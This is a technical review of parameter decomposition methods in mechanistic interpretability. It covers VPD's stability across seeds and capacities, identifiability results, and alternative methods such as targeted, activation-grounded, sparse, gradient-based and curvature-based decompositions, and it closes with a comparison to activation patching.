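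This argument excludes one kind of bad decomposition, but it doesn't prove that only one good decomposition is left. Suppose the data also contain $(1,-1)$, and all four inputs are equally common. The split into $A$ and $B$ then needs one part for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and two parts for the other inputs. The alternative split into $C$ and

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

needs two parts for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and one for the others. Both splits use six parts over the four inputs, and both survive every permitted removal. In both, each part is needed on three inputs, so VPD's frequency penalty doesn't break the tie. The random seed would decide which split training finds.

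### Giving the method more capacity

A method that discovers a network's parts should stop finding new ones once it has found them all. Transcoders instead split a general feature into several narrower ones when given more capacity, which is called feature splitting.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD on their four-layer language model with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original number of subcomponents, or from about 19,000 to 156,000. They counted a subcomponent as alive if it was active at least once per million tokens. (The figure of about 10,000 for the main decomposition uses a different definition, based on average importance.) The number alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction quality stayed about the same. They report the same pattern in every other model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD. By contrast, when they trained transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000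 features, nearly all the features were alive at both sizes.

A constant count means that spare capacity doesn't determine the number of parts. But the runs could still have found different parts, and the count could depend on other settings, such as the importance penalty.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also compared the parts themselves. They counted two parts from different runs as a match if the cosine between their output directions was above 0.5, then measured how many parts had more than one match in a run with eight times the capacity. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of features had more than one match in the large one. In the smallest VPD run, 2.7% of parts had more than one match in the largest.

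The 2.7% is less reassuring because the test only penalizes a subcomponent for having several matches in the larger run, so one that the larger run didn't find at all counts as a success. This probably happened often, since VPD's subcomponents generally had low similarity across runs. However, Bushnaq and colleagues report that the results were qualitatively stable for thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7, and at 0.3 many more subcomponents should have had at least one match. The test is good evidence that VPD splits features less than transcoders do, but the share of subcomponents with exactly one match would be better evidence of whether VPD finds the same parts each time.

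### Agreement between random seeds

A more direct check is to run the same method several times with different random seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD and four kinds of transcoder five times each on the same language model. For each part in one run, they found the part in another run with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. An average of 1 would mean that every part reappeared exactly.

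| Parts compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents grouped into components | 0.32 |
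| Untrained VPD, read or write vectors | 0.13 |
| Untrained VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |

The score of 0.28 for whole subcomponents is less bad than it looks next to the scores for single vectors, because the cosine between two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines between their write vectors and between their read vectors. Two subcomponents with a cosine of 0.5 for each pair of vectors have a cosine of only 0.25 as matrices. The score is also far above the 0.01 for untrained subcomponents, so the runs have something in common. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which is a loose match. The average also doesn't show whether every subcomponent has a loose counterpart in the other run, or whether about a quarter have nearly exact counterparts and the rest have none.

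Part of the gap between VPD and the best transcoders comes from the training objective. VPD is trained on the model's final output, and transcoders trained the same way do slightly worse than VPD's read and write vectors. A transcoder trained layer by layer has to match all 768 activations that an MLP layer outputs, which leaves it less freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues don't normally train VPD layer by layer because some of those activations are interference that doesn't affect the model's final output.

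Agreement between seeds also doesn't prove that a method has found the network's real parts. The per-layer transcoders that score 0.81 find much the same features every time at one size, but different ones at another. In transcoders of the same kind, 57% of features had several matches at a larger size. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits, the sets of parts that cause a behaviour, for six tasks in five language models. Circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers were highly consistent, but removing one task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's circuit did. Most of the parts were shared across tasks, so the circuits were reproducible without being specific to their tasks.

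Bushnaq and colleagues respond to the low scores by questioning whether a network has a single correct decomposition. Neural networks are highly degenerate, meaning that many different weight settings work equally well, and this may be why training succeeds so often. They think it "quite possible" that a network likewise has a space of optimal decompositions, all mechanistically faithful, meaning that removing unimportant components in any combination, fully or partly, would not change the output. They would like decompositions to agree across seeds, but they care more about mechanistic faithfulness.

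This could be right, and the tie between two ways of splitting a copying layer is a small example. But all five runs decomposed the same frozen network. The fact that many networks can perform a task doesn't imply that any one of them has many equally good decompositions. There are two less interesting explanations for the low scores. One is that the seeds chose different arbitrary splits of the same higher-rank components, as they could with the identity matrix. Grouping should then have raised the score a lot, but it raised it only from 0.28 to 0.32, though the grouping method was rough. The other is that training stopped at a different imperfect solution each time. This is hard to dismiss because the main decomposition fails under a long adversarial search, and at least one decomposition has to pass the test of faithfulness before several can be called equally faithful.

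### Toy models whose known answer changed

Toy models avoid these doubts only if researchers know the right answer independently of the method they are testing. In the compressed-computation model, which computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, the supposed right answer has changed twice.

The first change was in the neurons' output matrix, which APD had split into 100 parts and SPD treated as a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey say they had been unsure which result to expect. They concluded that SPD's result was right and that APD's was wrong because of a poor choice of $k$, the number of active components. As evidence, they note that some of APD's parts included pieces of a second function and that SPD matched the neurons' contributions more closely.

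A geometric argument also supports SPD's answer. Nothing nonlinear follows the output matrix, so removing a rank-one piece $UV^\top$ changes the output unless $V$ is at right angles to the neurons' activations. A piece that served only one function would need a $V$ at right angles to the activation patterns of the other 99. But 99 patterns over 50 neurons normally span the whole space, so no such $V$ exists. The matrix that feeds the neurons doesn't have this problem, because its 100 input directions lie in a 1,000-dimensional stream.

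That argument assumes that removals must leave the output exactly unchanged. If the patterns overlap only slightly, removing the other pieces causes small errors, and a researcher who accepts those errors can count 100 parts. SPD split the matrix into about 100 parts when the importance penalty was too high, and its reconstruction errors rose. Whether the matrix has one part or 100 therefore depends partly on how much error one allows.

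The other change concerns what the network computes. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced its performance to a side effect of the architecture. The network writes each of its 100 inputs into the stream along a random direction. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only approximately at right angles, so reading one input back also picks up a little of every other input, typically about 3%. The MLP layer can lower its error by correcting this. Its actual target is

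$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the small matrix $M$ mixes the inputs together.

A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.0833 per function. The original network had a lower error, which had suggested that it was computing all 100 in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues trained the MLP layer directly on the target above so that they could vary $M$. With $M$ set to zero and sparse inputs, the layer's error was no longer below 0.0833. When they trained a network with the mixing and then continued training without it, the error immediately rose to that level. Increasing $M$ lowered the error, up to a point. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 directions that matter most in $M$. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain the mechanism, and weights they built from $M$ alone reproduced only part of the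 advantage.

SPD's result for the input matrix still holds, because the researchers compared the subcomponents with what each neuron contributes to each output in the real network. But the result is now weaker evidence that SPD can decompose computation in superposition, since this network probably doesn't compute in superposition. This case also shows how easily people can be wrong about the right answer, even for a network with one MLP layer that they designed themselves.

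In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) built a replacement. They removed the residual connection, which sets $M$ to zero, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Ignoring half of the functions leaves a few large errors, which the fourth power penalises much more than the square does. The resulting network computes all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss is about 28 times lower than that of a network that handles only half of them.

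Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out most of how the network does this. Each input switches on its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. The output matrix is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix (the best linear way to undo it). Given the sets, three numbers are enough to rebuild a network whose loss is only 1.13 times the original's. They plan to use the model to test parameter decomposition.

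This will be a better test than the old model, but it may not settle the argument over the output matrix, which still has to read 100 patterns from 50 neurons with no nonlinearity afterwards. Even someone who knows how the network works could count the matrix as one part, a single pseudoinverse, or as 100 readings with a little leakage between them.

### Rank, grouping and data

The answer depends partly on using rank as the measure of simplicity. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a theoretical network that packs 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. The circuits form groups of eight that share their origin or target neurons, so the sum of each group also has rank one. Only VPD's frequency penalty favors 64 parts over eight. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that a short description of the weights in use isn't the same as a short description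 of the computation, which is what researchers want.

Further choices arise when researchers group subcomponents into larger components. Bushnaq and colleagues developed an algorithm for this that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha r_i),$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in group $i$, and $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which at least one of them is important. The first term favours fewer groups and the second favours smaller ones. Each subcomponent starts in its own group. The algorithm repeatedly merges two groups, choosing at random among the cheapest merges to avoid getting stuck, until only one group is left. It then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the total.

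The result depends heavily on $\alpha$. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two subcomponents are important equally often. With $\alpha = 1$, merging them is worthwhile if the second is important on more than 13% of the tokens where the first is. With $\alpha = 10$, the threshold is 60%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully, and they rarely used the groups because single subcomponents were already fairly easy to interpret. The algorithm also looks only for subcomponents that are important at the same position in the text, so it can miss a mechanism such as an induction head, whose query and key subcomponents may never be important at the same position.

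The timing of the grouping also matters. If two subcomponents contribute +2 and −2 to an output, VPD has to mark both as important. If they belonged to one component from the start, researchers would only scale them together, so their contributions would cancel and the component would be unimportant. VPD groups subcomponents after training, so its test is stricter than the definition of a component requires. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

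The split also depends on the data, as with APD on the copying layer. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a language model on a narrow subset of text to save compute. If that subset were medical articles, for example, the method could merge parts that are always used together there but not always together in other text.

### Results on identifiability

In statistics, a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues applied this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They used networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that each computed it perfectly alone, and on average 536 ways to interpret each subnetwork as a set of logic gates. With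 five neurons per layer, the median number of interpretations was 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

Learned masks face the same problem, since Méloux and colleagues tested each subnetwork with everything else removed. They did not test parameter decomposition, so the result's implications for it are less clear. One remedy they discuss is to require a causal reason for leaving a part out of an explanation, and VPD's test of unimportant subcomponents is such a requirement.

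*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits for one task. If the contributions of a network's connections are roughly additive, different subsets of connections will often have nearly the same total. For example, forty contributions between −1 and 1 have about a trillion subsets. Their totals all lie between −40 and 40, so an interval of width 0.001 in that range contains about 14 million totals on average. As long as the model's answer scores higher than the alternatives by some margin, such small differences don't change the prediction. The paper proves that circuits with little overlap can therefore be faithful to the same task.

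This proof doesn't carry over directly to VPD. Two subsets can have the same total because the contributions they leave out cancel. Restoring only some of those contributions would then change the output, which VPD's test is designed to catch. Real redundancy is a more serious difficulty. If either of two parts is enough for an output, VPD can mark one as important and the other as unimportant, and its losses may not favor either choice.

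There is some evidence of such redundancy in pretrained language models, though in their activations rather than their weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three small models on questions that take two steps to answer. Patching in 12 neurons' values from the first step often made a model rank the intermediate answer above the final one, such as "Simba" above "Scar". In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, the 12 neurons contained two non-overlapping subsets that each had the same effect. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer.

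Méloux and colleagues also ask whether explanations need to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Decompositions from different seeds might be related in this way. An average cosine of 0.28 doesn't settle the question, but researchers could test it by using each decomposition to predict how the model will behave after a particular mechanism is removed. If the predictions agree and are correct, choosing between the decompositions is much like choosing coordinates. If they conflict, at least one decomposition is wrong about the network.

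## Cheaper and different ways to split the weights, 2025 and 2026

As of July 2026, the largest language model with a full parameter decomposition was still the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with VPD. That decomposition covered 28 million weights. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) expect that decomposing frontier models will require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known answer to guide the engineering.

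Much of the compute goes to running the network in pieces many times over. A matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs takes about $2d_{\text{in}}d_{\text{out}}$ arithmetic operations per token, while $C$ separately masked subcomponents take $2C(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix with 1,600 subcomponents, roughly VPD's average, the subcomponents take 2.6 times as many operations as the original matrix. Each training step runs the masked network forward and backward for every reconstruction loss, and again for every round of the adversarial search. Each step also trains the network that predicts causal importances, which in VPD is far larger than the layers being decomposed.

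Six alternatives from 2025 and 2026 avoid some or all of this work. Some cover only part of what the network does, and most drop VPD's requirement that the output be preserved under any combination of removals.

### Decomposing only what chosen data use

Vigouroux and Sharkey propose targeted parameter decomposition, which looks only for the parts of a network that matter on data the researcher has chosen. Running SPD on such narrow data alone, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* does with two sentences about athletes, leaves too many possible decompositions. Suppose a unit computes $h = 2a + 3b$, and $b$ is zero throughout the chosen data. The row $(2, 7)$ then reproduces the unit as well as $(2, 0)$ does, because the 7 is always multiplied by zero. Removing $(2, 7)$ from the network would do arbitrary damage wherever $b$ is not zero.

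Targeted decomposition therefore trains on two streams of data, the target data and ordinary text. It writes each matrix as

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^\top + m_\Delta \Bigl(W - \sum_c U_c V_c^\top\Bigr),$$

where the term in brackets is VPD's Δ-component, which here serves as a catch-all. On target data, an adversarial search can set $m_\Delta$ anywhere between 0 and 1, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without the catch-all's help. On ordinary text, $m_\Delta$ stays at 1. The importance penalty applies to subcomponents on both streams but never to the catch-all, so anything that only ordinary text uses ends up in the catch-all.

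In the example, the row $(2, 7)$ leaves $(0, -4)$ in the catch-all. On ordinary text with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the unit should return 3, but it returns −4 if the mask removes the row. Training would have to mark the row as important on that text and incur the penalty. The row $(2, 0)$ leaves $(0, 3)$, so the unit returns 3 on the same text whether or not the mask removes the row.

Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted three inputs in the toy model that computes 100 functions and recovered exactly the three matching parts of the input matrix. Training took about 500 steps instead of 2,500.

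They then targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents instead of 9,972. They report that the reconstruction was at least as accurate. When they ran the model with only those subcomponents, its predictions on CSS stayed fairly close to the original's, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other language they tried, the divergence was at least 2, and the model tended to repeat one word, such as "the" in English. The targeted run produced 16% as many subcomponents with 7% of the compute, so most of the saving came from looking for fewer subcomponents, and a smaller part from using less compute to find each one.

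When Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", they found 77 subcomponents in the four-layer model. The same prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition. These counts are not quite comparable, because two parts of one matrix that always act together on the target data, at constant strengths, can merge into a single rank-one piece. The choice of data therefore affects how finely the method splits the network.

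The largest model they decomposed this way has 12 layers and 85 million weights outside the embeddings. They targeted the same two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". When they removed the subcomponents specific to one prompt, the model could no longer complete that prompt correctly, while its output on general text barely changed, with divergences below 0.01. They also swapped the write vectors of two subcomponents, after which the model completed the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np". This is good evidence that the subcomponents correspond to something in the network, since training never optimised for swaps. The swap worked for both pairs they tried, though short memorised phrases are an easy case.

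Backups are a more serious problem for this method than for VPD, because any backup it marks as unimportant goes into the catch-all. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number through either of two attention layers, and the decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved. A coarse test also gave preliminary signs that the CSS decomposition had missed some backups. Someone who used the method to delete a capability could therefore leave a working copy behind.

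### Tying weight components to activation features

Besides the unsuccessful test of VPD on Gemma-2-2B, *Weights Read and Write Features* presents Cao and colleagues' method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). They argue that a matrix can be split in too many ways to choose one from the weights alone, and that the model's activations can help. Ideally, each weight component would read or write only a few activation features. Checking this directly would mean testing every component against every feature, which is about 1.4 billion pairs for a matrix with 36,864 of each.

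ASPD gets around this by pairing component $c$ with feature $c$ from the start. An encoder turns the residual stream vector $r$ into a list of feature strengths $s$, most of them zero, and a decoder $d$ rebuilds $r$ from them. The gate $g_c$ is 1 when feature $c$ is active and 0 otherwise, and the same gate switches the weight component on or off. Training minimises

$$\Bigl\lVert Wx - \sum_c g_c\, U_c (V_c^\top x)\Bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert r - d(s)\rVert^2.$$

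The first term compares the matrix's output before and after decomposition, so it needs no backpropagation through the later layers. The second term makes the gates usable as activation features.

Cao and colleagues tested ASPD on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, using 2 billion tokens of text each time. On the odd-one-out test that VPD had failed, where guessing scores 20%, the Qwen matrix's components scored 57% with ASPD and 22% with VPD. Removing selected ASPD components from that matrix had effects 6.7 times as concentrated on the intended features as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. Their variant derived from transcoders scored 60% on the odd-one-out test, so grounding in activations may matter more than the rest of ASPD's design. On Gemma-2-2B, however, ASPD scored 62% and the variant 29%.

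They also decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and looked for the well-known circuit for indirect object identification. In this task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced the circuit through attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, S-inhibition heads pass this information on, and name-mover heads copy the remaining name.

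To connect components in different layers, Cao and colleagues used the score

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[g_2\, g_1 (V_1^\top x)\bigr]\; U_1^\top V_2,$$

which is large when the first component writes strongly while the second is active, in a direction that the second one reads. Components in two earlier heads, one that detects repeated tokens and one induction head, turned out to be among the strongest inputs to an S-inhibition head in layer 8. Inside that head, removing one query component and one key component from the weights largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name. The analysis therefore refines a circuit of heads into a circuit of weight components, with a direct intervention to support one of its steps. But Cao and colleagues knew which heads to inspect, and some components remained coarse, such as one for "token following a name" where they had hoped for "token after John".

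ASPD drops the losses that make VPD's components add up to the original matrix and keep the model's output intact under partial removals. Cao and colleagues tested these losses and left them out because their effects on the scores were mixed or negative. The scores measure whether components are easy to describe and edit, so they would not reveal two components whose effects cancel when both are off. Training would not reveal such a pair either, because ASPD's gates keep inactive components fully off throughout. In this respect ASPD is closer to a transcoder than to VPD.

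### Two sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, also split a matrix into rank-one pieces $U_iV_i^\top$, but they require most entries of the read and write vectors to be zero. They call each nonzero entry an edge, since it connects the piece to one input or output coordinate. Given a budget of $K$ edges for the whole matrix, they minimise the error in its output,

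$$\mathbb{E}_x \Bigl\lVert Wx - \sum_i U_i V_i^\top x \Bigr\rVert^2.$$

Finding the best solution is computationally intractable, so the method uses a procedure from model compression. It alternates between refitting the write vectors with the read vectors fixed and refitting the read vectors with the write vectors fixed, keeping only the largest entries each time. This needs no auxiliary network and very little data. For one MLP matrix of GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens were enough to keep the rise in loss small, while transcoders and a modified VPD needed about a million. A variant uses only the weights.

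Sparse Weight Decomposition keeps all of its pieces on for every input, whereas VPD predicts which ones an input uses. The researcher then ranks the pieces for a given task by their estimated effect on the answer. In tests that replaced one matrix in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen3.5-27B, circuits built from these pieces needed far fewer edges to preserve the model's performance than circuits built from transcoder features or VPD components.

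That comparison favours sparse pieces almost by construction, because a single ordinary rank-one piece of this GPT-2 matrix connects to all 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, which makes 3,840 edges. The method also depends on the network's coordinates, because rotating the residual stream would turn a sparse write vector into a dense one.

It is also unclear how well the pieces could separate features in superposition. In an experiment on 12 such matrices, Yan and colleagues ranked 9,208 pieces, or about 767 per matrix, which is no more than each matrix's maximum rank. Unlike in singular value decomposition, the pieces don't have to be at right angles to each other.

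The pieces also only approximate the original weights. With a quarter as many edges as the matrix has weights, their sum differed from the original matrix by 37% to 42% of its size. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 matrices of GPT-2 small (they count query, key and value as one), the cross-entropy loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries on 16 million tokens lowered the loss to 3.44, but moved the replacement further from a factorisation of GPT-2's weights. They describe their circuits as local and non-unique, and present the method as a way to generate hypotheses with little computation, to be tested by other means.

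### Gradients instead of ablations

Neither method in this group trains on a masked network. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) decompose gradients. For each example, they pick another example at random, measure the difference $D$ between the network's two outputs, and compute the gradient $\nabla_W D$. This vector shows how small changes to the weights would move the first output towards or away from the second. The method then learns a set of low-rank directions in parameter space so that a few of them are enough to rebuild each gradient.

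The method worked well on toy models. One network mapped ten inputs to ten outputs through a five-dimensional layer, so its computations had to share weights. The method found one direction per input, with a reconstruction error of 6.4%. The error was 32% on a deeper network that squared each of five numbers, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute mostly to a setting that allowed too few directions per example. The largest language model they tested had 8 million parameters and was trained on children's stories. They decomposed only one attention block, into 100 directions, with an error of 40%, but many of the directions were easy to interpret. One mattered after "Thank" and affected the prediction of "you".

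These directions describe how the network's behaviour would respond to a change in its weights. Unlike VPD's subcomponents, they don't add up to the weights, and a direction may include a connection that the network doesn't have. For example, if a unit computes $h = 2a + 0b$, the gradient of $h$ with respect to the second weight is $b$, which is usually not zero. Chrisman and colleagues could switch off a computation in a simple toy model by moving the weights far enough along one direction, but they warn that this is less straightforward when the effect of a change isn't linear. Gradients can also miss important weights, as APD's attributions could when a softmax was saturated.

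*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses second derivatives instead. These measure the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. Earlier studies had found high curvature around individual memorised examples. Merullo and colleagues point out that when curvature is averaged over many examples, it is low in the directions used for memorisation and high in those used by shared mechanisms. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised passages has a curvature of 10 in a direction of its own, while a shared mechanism gives every passage a curvature of 1 in the same direction. The average curvature is then 0.01 in each private direction and 1 in the shared one.

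Computing the full matrix of second derivatives is out of the question for a large model, so they use an approximation called K-FAC. They run about 20 million tokens through the model and record the activations $a$ that enter a weight matrix and the gradients $g$ at its output. The averages of $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ have eigenvectors $v_j$ and $u_i$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$. The matrix is then exactly

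$$W = \sum_{i,j} (u_i^\top W v_j)\, u_i v_j^\top,$$

and the estimated curvature of piece $(i, j)$ is $\lambda_i \mu_j$. This costs very little, and the pieces add up to the original weights automatically. But there are as many pieces as weights, and their read and write directions are at right angles, so they can't separate features in superposition. They work as a scale from widely shared to rarely used directions, and a single piece need not be a mechanism.

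To test the scale, Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature pieces from six MLP matrices in three layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. After the edit, the model recited only 3.4% of a held-out set of training passages that it could recite before. Its scores were 95% to 106% of the original on logical reasoning, 74% to 86% on recalling facts without a source text, and 66% to 74% on arithmetic. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

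They also compared the edit with a weight mask that other researchers designed to remove memorised text. The mask did about as well on passages from the collection it was trained on, leaving 6.0%. On famous quotations it left 60.0%, compared with 16.1% for the curvature edit. However, singular value decomposition, which uses no data to split the matrix, left 3.0% on the passages and 17.5% on the quotations, with slightly less damage to ordinary prediction. Curvature had a clearer advantage in an image classifier trained with some random labels, where both edits removed most of the memorised labels but the curvature edit gave higher accuracy on new images (71.7% against 67.8%).

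The drop in arithmetic performance may mean that the model memorised sums, or that it calculates them with precise mechanisms that are used on few texts. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, since low average curvature only shows that changing the weights in a given direction hardly affects the loss on most text.

### Training a sparse network from the start

A more radical alternative is to train a network whose weights are easier to read from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights kept fell gradually, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Having so few connections makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons.

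They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, and trained masks on neurons and other activations to find the smallest circuit that could do each task. At the same pretraining loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections in sparse models as in dense ones. Removing a circuit from the full network severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

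The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections in the whole network, including those 9, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could trace the circuit without choosing a task first.

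A circuit for closing nested lists measures depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This led to the prediction that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The sparse model did make this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models. This suggests that sparse and dense models may share some mechanisms, though the evidence is indirect.

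Sparse training produces small circuits and makes more individual weights interpretable, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description that works. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and asked a language model to describe where each removal changed the predictions. A weight passed their test if, on new text, restoring it only where the description applied recovered most of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else did not. Of the nonzero weights they sampled, 15% passed in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models.

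The main obstacle is compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and they don't expect such models to reach the frontier. Barez and colleagues report that it remains difficult to keep a model interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained weight-sparse models with 416 million parameters, but at most 90% of the weights were zero, a much weaker constraint than allowing only one weight in 1,000 to be nonzero.

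A sparse model is also a different network from any dense model that people want to understand. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a frozen dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's before every attention and MLP layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. These results show that the signal has a counterpart in the dense model's activations, but not that the dense weights compute it in the same way. Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary.

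Yan and colleagues made GPT-2 sparse by factorising and retraining it. The resulting model reached about the same loss as a sparse model trained from scratch with as many nonzero weights (3.44 against 3.45), but used under 1% of the text. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits they found in the model trained from scratch did almost no harm. This result is weaker than Gao and colleagues', but about a third of the weights in the model trained from scratch were nonzero, so it is a poor test of extreme sparsity.

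### How the six methods compare

The compute figures in the table come from separate studies and have different baselines. The last two columns show which of VPD's two main requirements each method keeps.

| Method | Largest use | Reported cost | Do the parts sum to the original weights? | Does training test partial removals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted decomposition | 12-layer model, 85 million weights | 7% of VPD's compute, for CSS only | Yes, with the catch-all | Yes |
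| Activation-grounded decomposition | One matrix of Qwen-3-8B; all 72 of GPT-2 small | 2 billion tokens for each single matrix | Not required | No |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | One matrix of Qwen3.5-27B; all 48 of GPT-2 small | Under 1% of the data that trained alternatives use | Approximately | No |
| Local loss landscape decomposition | One attention block of an 8-million-parameter model | No total given | No | No |
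| Loss-curvature decomposition | Six matrices of OLMo-2 7B | Statistics from 20 million tokens | Yes, exactly | No |
| Weight-sparse training | New models, up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model | There is no original network | No |

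## What interventions on weights show that activation patching does not

Suppose a weight matrix $W$ contains the subcomponent $UV^\top$, and a researcher scales that subcomponent by a number $m$ between 0 and 1. On an input $x$, the matrix's output changes from $Wx$ to

$$W'x = Wx - (1-m)\,U\,(V^\top x).$$

Since $V^\top x$ is a single number, the change is a multiple of the write vector $U$. With $V = (1,2)$, $U = (3,1)$ and $x = (1,1)$, fully removing the subcomponent subtracts $(9,3)$ from the output. The researcher could instead leave the weights alone and subtract $(9,3)$ from the output directly, and everything later in the network would receive the same numbers.

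On a single input, any change to a weight matrix $W$ has the same effect as some change to its output, and the reverse is also true. To shift the output by any vector $\delta$ on a nonzero input $x$, one can add the matrix $\delta x^\top / \lVert x \rVert^2$ to $W$. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) similarly notes in a footnote that, for whole components, replacing activations with zero is generally equivalent to setting weights to zero. So on a single input, ablating weights can't reveal anything that a well-chosen change to the activations could not.

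On a second input, $x = (2,0)$, removing the subcomponent subtracts $(6,2)$, while the old patch would still subtract $(9,3)$. A weight edit makes the change depend on the input, but a researcher can make the same change to activations by recomputing $V^\top x$ for each input. Some activation methods already work this way. For example, deleting a direction $u$ of length 1 from the output on every run replaces $Wx$ with $(I - uu^\top)Wx$, which is the same as replacing $W$ with $(I - uu^\top)W$.

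If weights have an advantage, it must therefore come from how researchers choose the pieces, or from how widely they test them.

### Finding the transformation

In the podcast interview *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* (The Cognitive Revolution), Sharkey argued that activation methods find the variables a network uses in its computations, while parameter decomposition tries to find the computations themselves. He gave the example of a network that recognises cats. Its activations may differ between cats in two positions, so a method that looks only at activations could return two features. But if the rest of the network processes both in the same way, the network has only one cat variable.

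Patching can settle this example too. Suppose the two positions produce the activations $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the next layer reads only the first number. Overwriting the $-1$ with 1 then changes nothing. Inspecting the weights gives the same answer with fewer experiments, because a zero in the read vector rules out an effect for every value of the second number, while each patch tests only one value. But the number of experiments is the only difference here. A matrix is linear, so changing its inputs one at a time and recording its outputs would recover every entry.

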